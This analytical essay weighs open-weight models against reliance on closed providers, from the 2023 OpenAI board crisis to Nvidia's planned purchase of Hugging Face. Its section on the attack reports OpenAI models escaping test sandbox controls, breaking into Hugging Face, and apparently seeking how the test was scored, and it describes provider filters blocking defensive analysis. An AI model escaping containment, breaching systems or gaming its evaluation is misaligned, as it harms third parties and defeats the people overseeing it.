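The objection rests on closed labs being able to stop a dangerous model. They also need someone willing to do it, and OpenAI's board was supposed to have that role. The directors could replace a chief executive who pressed ahead with something reckless, but the same power threatened customers' access to OpenAI's models.

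The AI researcher Gary Marcus sided with the board. Mollman (2023) reported in *OpenAI investors’ race to reinstate Sam Altman makes tech expert Gary Marcus* that the investors' campaign to bring Altman back made Marcus feel sick to his stomach. Ng was torn. He wrote that in most companies, board oversight of the chief executive would be good governance, and a fired chief executive rallying the staff to get the job back would be a sign of "awful governance". But he was glad it had happened at OpenAI, because the board had nearly destroyed so much value "for no apparent reason".

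His last phrase suggests why the directors failed. They never gave the staff a reason they could judge. Even Shear, the chief executive the directors had just appointed, threatened to resign unless they produced evidence against Altman, according to The Batch. Directors who had found and could document a specific danger might have kept more support, but the crisis didn't show whether that's true. It also didn't show whether the board could have withdrawn a product, because the board never tried. Some withdrawals don't need a board, as when OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o without replacing anyone.

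The board's power therefore makes a closed lab a riskier supplier but a safer keeper of a dangerous model, though the safety advantage looks smaller since November 2023. The boards of companies that publish open weights can also refuse to release a model, but they have to decide before anyone has downloaded it.

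## How the argument fared from 2024 to 2026

The board crisis ended before any customer lost access to a model, so it did not fully test Delangue's argument about relying on one provider. Several later events came closer to testing it, including an attack on Hugging Face.

### Whether customers moved

The Wall Street Journal had found by January 2024 that companies were adding suppliers without dropping OpenAI. In a July 2026 interview with Theo Jaffee and Sofia Puccini, published by the venture firm a16z, Delangue favored going further and routing work across specialized models. Routing software sends each request to the model that suits it, for example an easy question to a small, cheap model and a hard one to an expensive model. A company that does this already has prompts, tests and contracts for more than one model, even if it set them up only to save money, so it can switch quickly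 if a provider fails.

The evidence that customers moved to open weights is weaker. Quartz reported 50,000 organizations on Hugging Face in the autumn of 2023, and Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) gives more than 200,000 companies. That is a lot of growth, but a company where one employee once downloaded a dataset counts the same as one that runs its whole business on open models.

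In a post praising Hugging Face, the venture firm Betaworks puts the open-weight share of "production tokens" (the pieces of text that models process in working products) at 28%, rising to 62% two months later in 2026. If the use of closed models stayed flat, the use of open ones must have more than quadrupled. That could happen if a few very large users switched, or if there was a change in whose traffic was counted. Betaworks doesn't show where the numbers come from, so they are weak evidence about what the typical business did.

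In September 2026, customers who had only added a second closed provider were reminded that several providers can have trouble at once. Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* that ChatGPT had gone down for the second time in three days, and that Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok were having trouble at the same time. The faults may have been unrelated, or people locked out of one service may have overloaded the others.

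### OpenAI's open models, and the remaining gap

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and worked with Hugging Face on the launch. They were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The license allows commercial use, and the larger model fits on a single high-end graphics card. OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-5, which came out two days later.

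With gpt-oss, a customer could now keep an OpenAI model running during an outage at OpenAI, or after OpenAI had stopped offering it. But gpt-oss would have been poor protection against the danger of November 2023. If OpenAI's staff had left, neither its open nor its closed models would have had successors, because both depended on the same people. A customer needs a model from a different developer to guard against that risk.

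In 2023, self-hosting usually meant accepting a clearly weaker model, but the gap is now much smaller. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Chinese labs had released open models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, that rivaled leading American ones on benchmarks at a much lower cost.

Benchmark scores don't guarantee that a model will do equally well on a particular company's work, so a business that wants a backup model still has to test it on its own product first.

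Leading open models are also much harder to run than MPT-7B was in 2023. The largest now have around a trillion weights, which take up about a terabyte at one byte each, or roughly 70 times MPT-7B's 14 gigabytes. Many businesses will therefore rent such a model from a hosting company rather than run it themselves.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's computers. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model. The evaluator METR later found that the models' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

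Hugging Face noticed the break-in before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company used AI to reconstruct the attacker's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the material to leading models through commercial APIs, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the attacker's data and the credentials in it never left the company.

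This is better evidence for open weights than anything that happened in November 2023. The commercial services were running normally and nobody had withdrawn a model, yet Hugging Face couldn't use them for an urgent job. A second closed provider might not have helped, because providers filter for similar dangers. In the invented example of two suppliers, this filtering would be part of the shared risk, which a third closed supplier barely reduces but a self-hosted model can avoid.

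The account comes from Hugging Face, which doesn't say which providers it tried. ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* points out that OpenAI's post on the incident mentions the use of open-source models but not the reason for it. Providers could also solve much of the problem without releasing weights, by vetting security teams in advance and relaxing the filters for them. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own computers before an attack. Attackers can also run the same model without filters.

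Smaller companies may find that advice expensive to follow. One reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether a firm without a large server could do the same analysis. Another replied that four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop AI computers, would be enough.

Sherman's article draws attention to another dependence, since an American company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against an American one. Z.AI can't withdraw GLM-5.2, but Hugging Face has no control over whether Z.AI releases the next version. Fortune also reported fears that officials in Washington would restrict open models. More than twenty companies, including Hugging Face and Nvidia, had signed a letter asking the government to support them.

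### What Delangue asked of OpenAI

OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models were behind the attack. Its post ended with a line from Delangue: "AI safety won’t be solved by any single company working in secret." The line was closer to his 2023 testimony, in which he said outsiders should be able to study AI systems, than to his CNBC remarks about customers. He also asked OpenAI for the agents' records and for $100 million of computing power.

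OpenAI partly met the first request. By 29 July it had contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page report on the attack and added a seven-point update to its own post, according to Fortune (2026). It promised more after an internal review and later published a technical report on the incident and its planned security changes. A company chooses what to include in a report, whereas complete records would let outsiders check its account. METR's separate investigation partly made up for this limitation. It is unclear whether OpenAI agreed to hand over the full records or to provide the computing power.

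The attack also showed how much users of open models depend on Hugging Face. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. If the intruders had altered a popular model, everyone who downloaded it afterwards could have received the altered copy, including businesses that had chosen open weights to be safer.

### The sale to Nvidia

In November 2023, the analyst Mike Gualtieri and the investor Gaurav Tewari doubted that start-ups funded by technology giants could stay neutral. Hugging Face had a reasonable defense at the time, because its investors competed with one another in chips and cloud computing, and no single investor controlled the company.

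Hugging Face reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025. Forlini, citing the Financial Times, writes that the deal would have valued the company at $7 billion and made Nvidia its largest minority shareholder, and that the founders wanted to stay independent. Delangue didn't confirm the offer and said that reports about the company's fundraising could be "quite far from reality".

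On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. That is nearly 130 times the $100 million in annual recurring revenue that the company had passed by July, so Nvidia was paying for more than the subscriptions. In Nvidia's announcement, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Delangue had approached him. Delangue told reporters that "the planets aligned" that summer. Six weeks earlier, in the interview about routing, he had said that competition, rather than consolidation, was essential to the industry.

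Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain open to models from every developer and that users could keep choosing their own clouds and chips. He also wrote that nobody would have to use Nvidia's computing power to build on the platform or deploy through it. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks corporate promises, lists four commitments. Three are in the notice Nvidia filed with the US securities regulator, but the one about computing power appears only in Huang's post.

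Reporters asked whether the deal would attract antitrust scrutiny. According to Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*, Delangue replied that closed APIs now hold much of the power in AI, and that Nvidia's backing for open models would create "some healthy competition" and spread that power more widely.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to want this. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are among its big customers, and Forlini notes that they are designing their own chips. If a few such companies ran nearly all AI, they could bargain hard with Nvidia or stop buying from it. Thousands of businesses running open models would have much less bargaining power, and most would need to get chips from another company. Nvidia's interests and Delangue's largely coincide on models. But his answer doesn't address power over chips, a market Nvidia dominates and where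 it gains nothing by helping its rivals.

### What the critics fear

The technology site The Register argued that regulators should block Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. *英伟达129亿美元收购Hugging Face，交易预计2027年完成* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, relays The Register's comparison with a carmaker that buys both the main fuel distribution channel and the main system for training mechanics. The article describes how Nvidia could quietly favor its own products without breaking a promise that its hardware won't be required, for instance by steering computing subsidies or giving those products better documentation.

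Eric Hartford, who created the open-weight model Dolphin, made the most specific version of this criticism to Forlini. Hugging Face maintains Transformers, a software library that he called "the gatekeeper for model releases", because a new model is much easier to use once the library supports it. He said the library already favored Nvidia's chips because so many people use them, and he expects Nvidia's ownership to give the maintainers a financial reason to favor them further. A new model might then work well on Nvidia's chips at release but on AMD's only weeks later, and outsiders would struggle to prove that the delay was deliberate.

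Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, answered that the company is "incentivized and motivated to keep this open and neutral", since the platform can grow only if developers trust it. His argument has some merit, because The Next Web (2026) calls neutrality a big reason that 18 million developers use the site. Developers would probably leave over an obvious restriction, but probably not over slightly slower support for a chip that most of them don't own.

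Nvidia's record with other open-source software gives some reason for doubt. Open Source For You's *Caffe Creator Quits NVIDIA Over Open Source Dispute* cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Nvidia bought the start-up LeptonAI in April 2025, pledged to open-source its platform by 2026, and then dropped the plan. Nvidia also announced its purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source program Slurm schedules work on many supercomputers. Telecom Live's *Nvidia acquisition of SchedMD sparks worry among AI specialists about software access* reports that the announcement worried specialists, though their worry isn't evidence that Nvidia has misused Slurm.

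### A model, a platform and a chipmaker

Delangue warned in 2023 against depending on a model that someone else controls. Open weights address that risk fairly well, and Nvidia's purchase doesn't change this, since Nvidia couldn't delete copies of Llama or GLM that businesses have already saved.

Depending on a hosting platform is a different problem. noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, a post from a small technology firm, notes that Hugging Face's software library uses the company's own web address by default. A program that requests a model by name goes there unless someone has told it to look elsewhere. If the site is down, a program that fetches its model each time it starts may fail, even though the model is open. A business can easily avoid this by storing its own copies and pointing its software at them. If Hugging Face declined or began to favor some developers, it would be harder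 to replace as a place to find new models and check that copies are genuine.

Dependence on a chipmaker is the hardest of the three to escape. Chips a customer already owns keep working whatever their maker does, so the danger builds slowly, through higher prices, long waits and software written for one brand. Downloading weights doesn't solve any of these problems, and someone who leaves a closed API to run a model at home may become a direct customer of Nvidia for the first time. AMD and Intel chips are alternatives only if the common software supports them properly, which is why Hartford's point about Transformers matters.

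The US Justice Department is looking into the last two kinds of dependence. Stan (2026) writes in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that officials are asking whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use the platform to hurt rivals. The department was already investigating how Nvidia sells its chips.

### Huang's resignation and return

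Huang's resignation on 12 November 2026 gave open-model developers their own version of OpenAI's crisis. Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) reported the next day that Delangue had reaffirmed his commitment to open-source AI amid uncertainty about Nvidia's strategy. Nathan Lambert, however, who had warned fellow advocates in 2023 that openness was no cure for corporate incompetence, called the resignation a major setback for American open models in *Open-source AI without Jensen* (2026). He thought Nvidia would still have a financial reason to support them, but that the generous funding had been Huang's personal bet and would very likely end. The Financial Times, as relayed in Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), also saw a possible gain for closed developers.

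Wolf's comparison with Linux had the same limit as in 2023. Downloaded models kept working, but someone had to fund new ones, and American open models had come to depend heavily on one company, and in Lambert's view on one man, for that funding.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and he resumed work on 1 December. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the purchase still needed regulatory clearance and that Delangue said the upheaval had not derailed it. About $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's shareholders and up to $1 billion to an employee retention program. Inside the Suits sensibly proposes testing Nvidia's promises for a year after the deal closes by checking whether developers can still upload, download and run a model built for AMD or Intel chips on equal terms.
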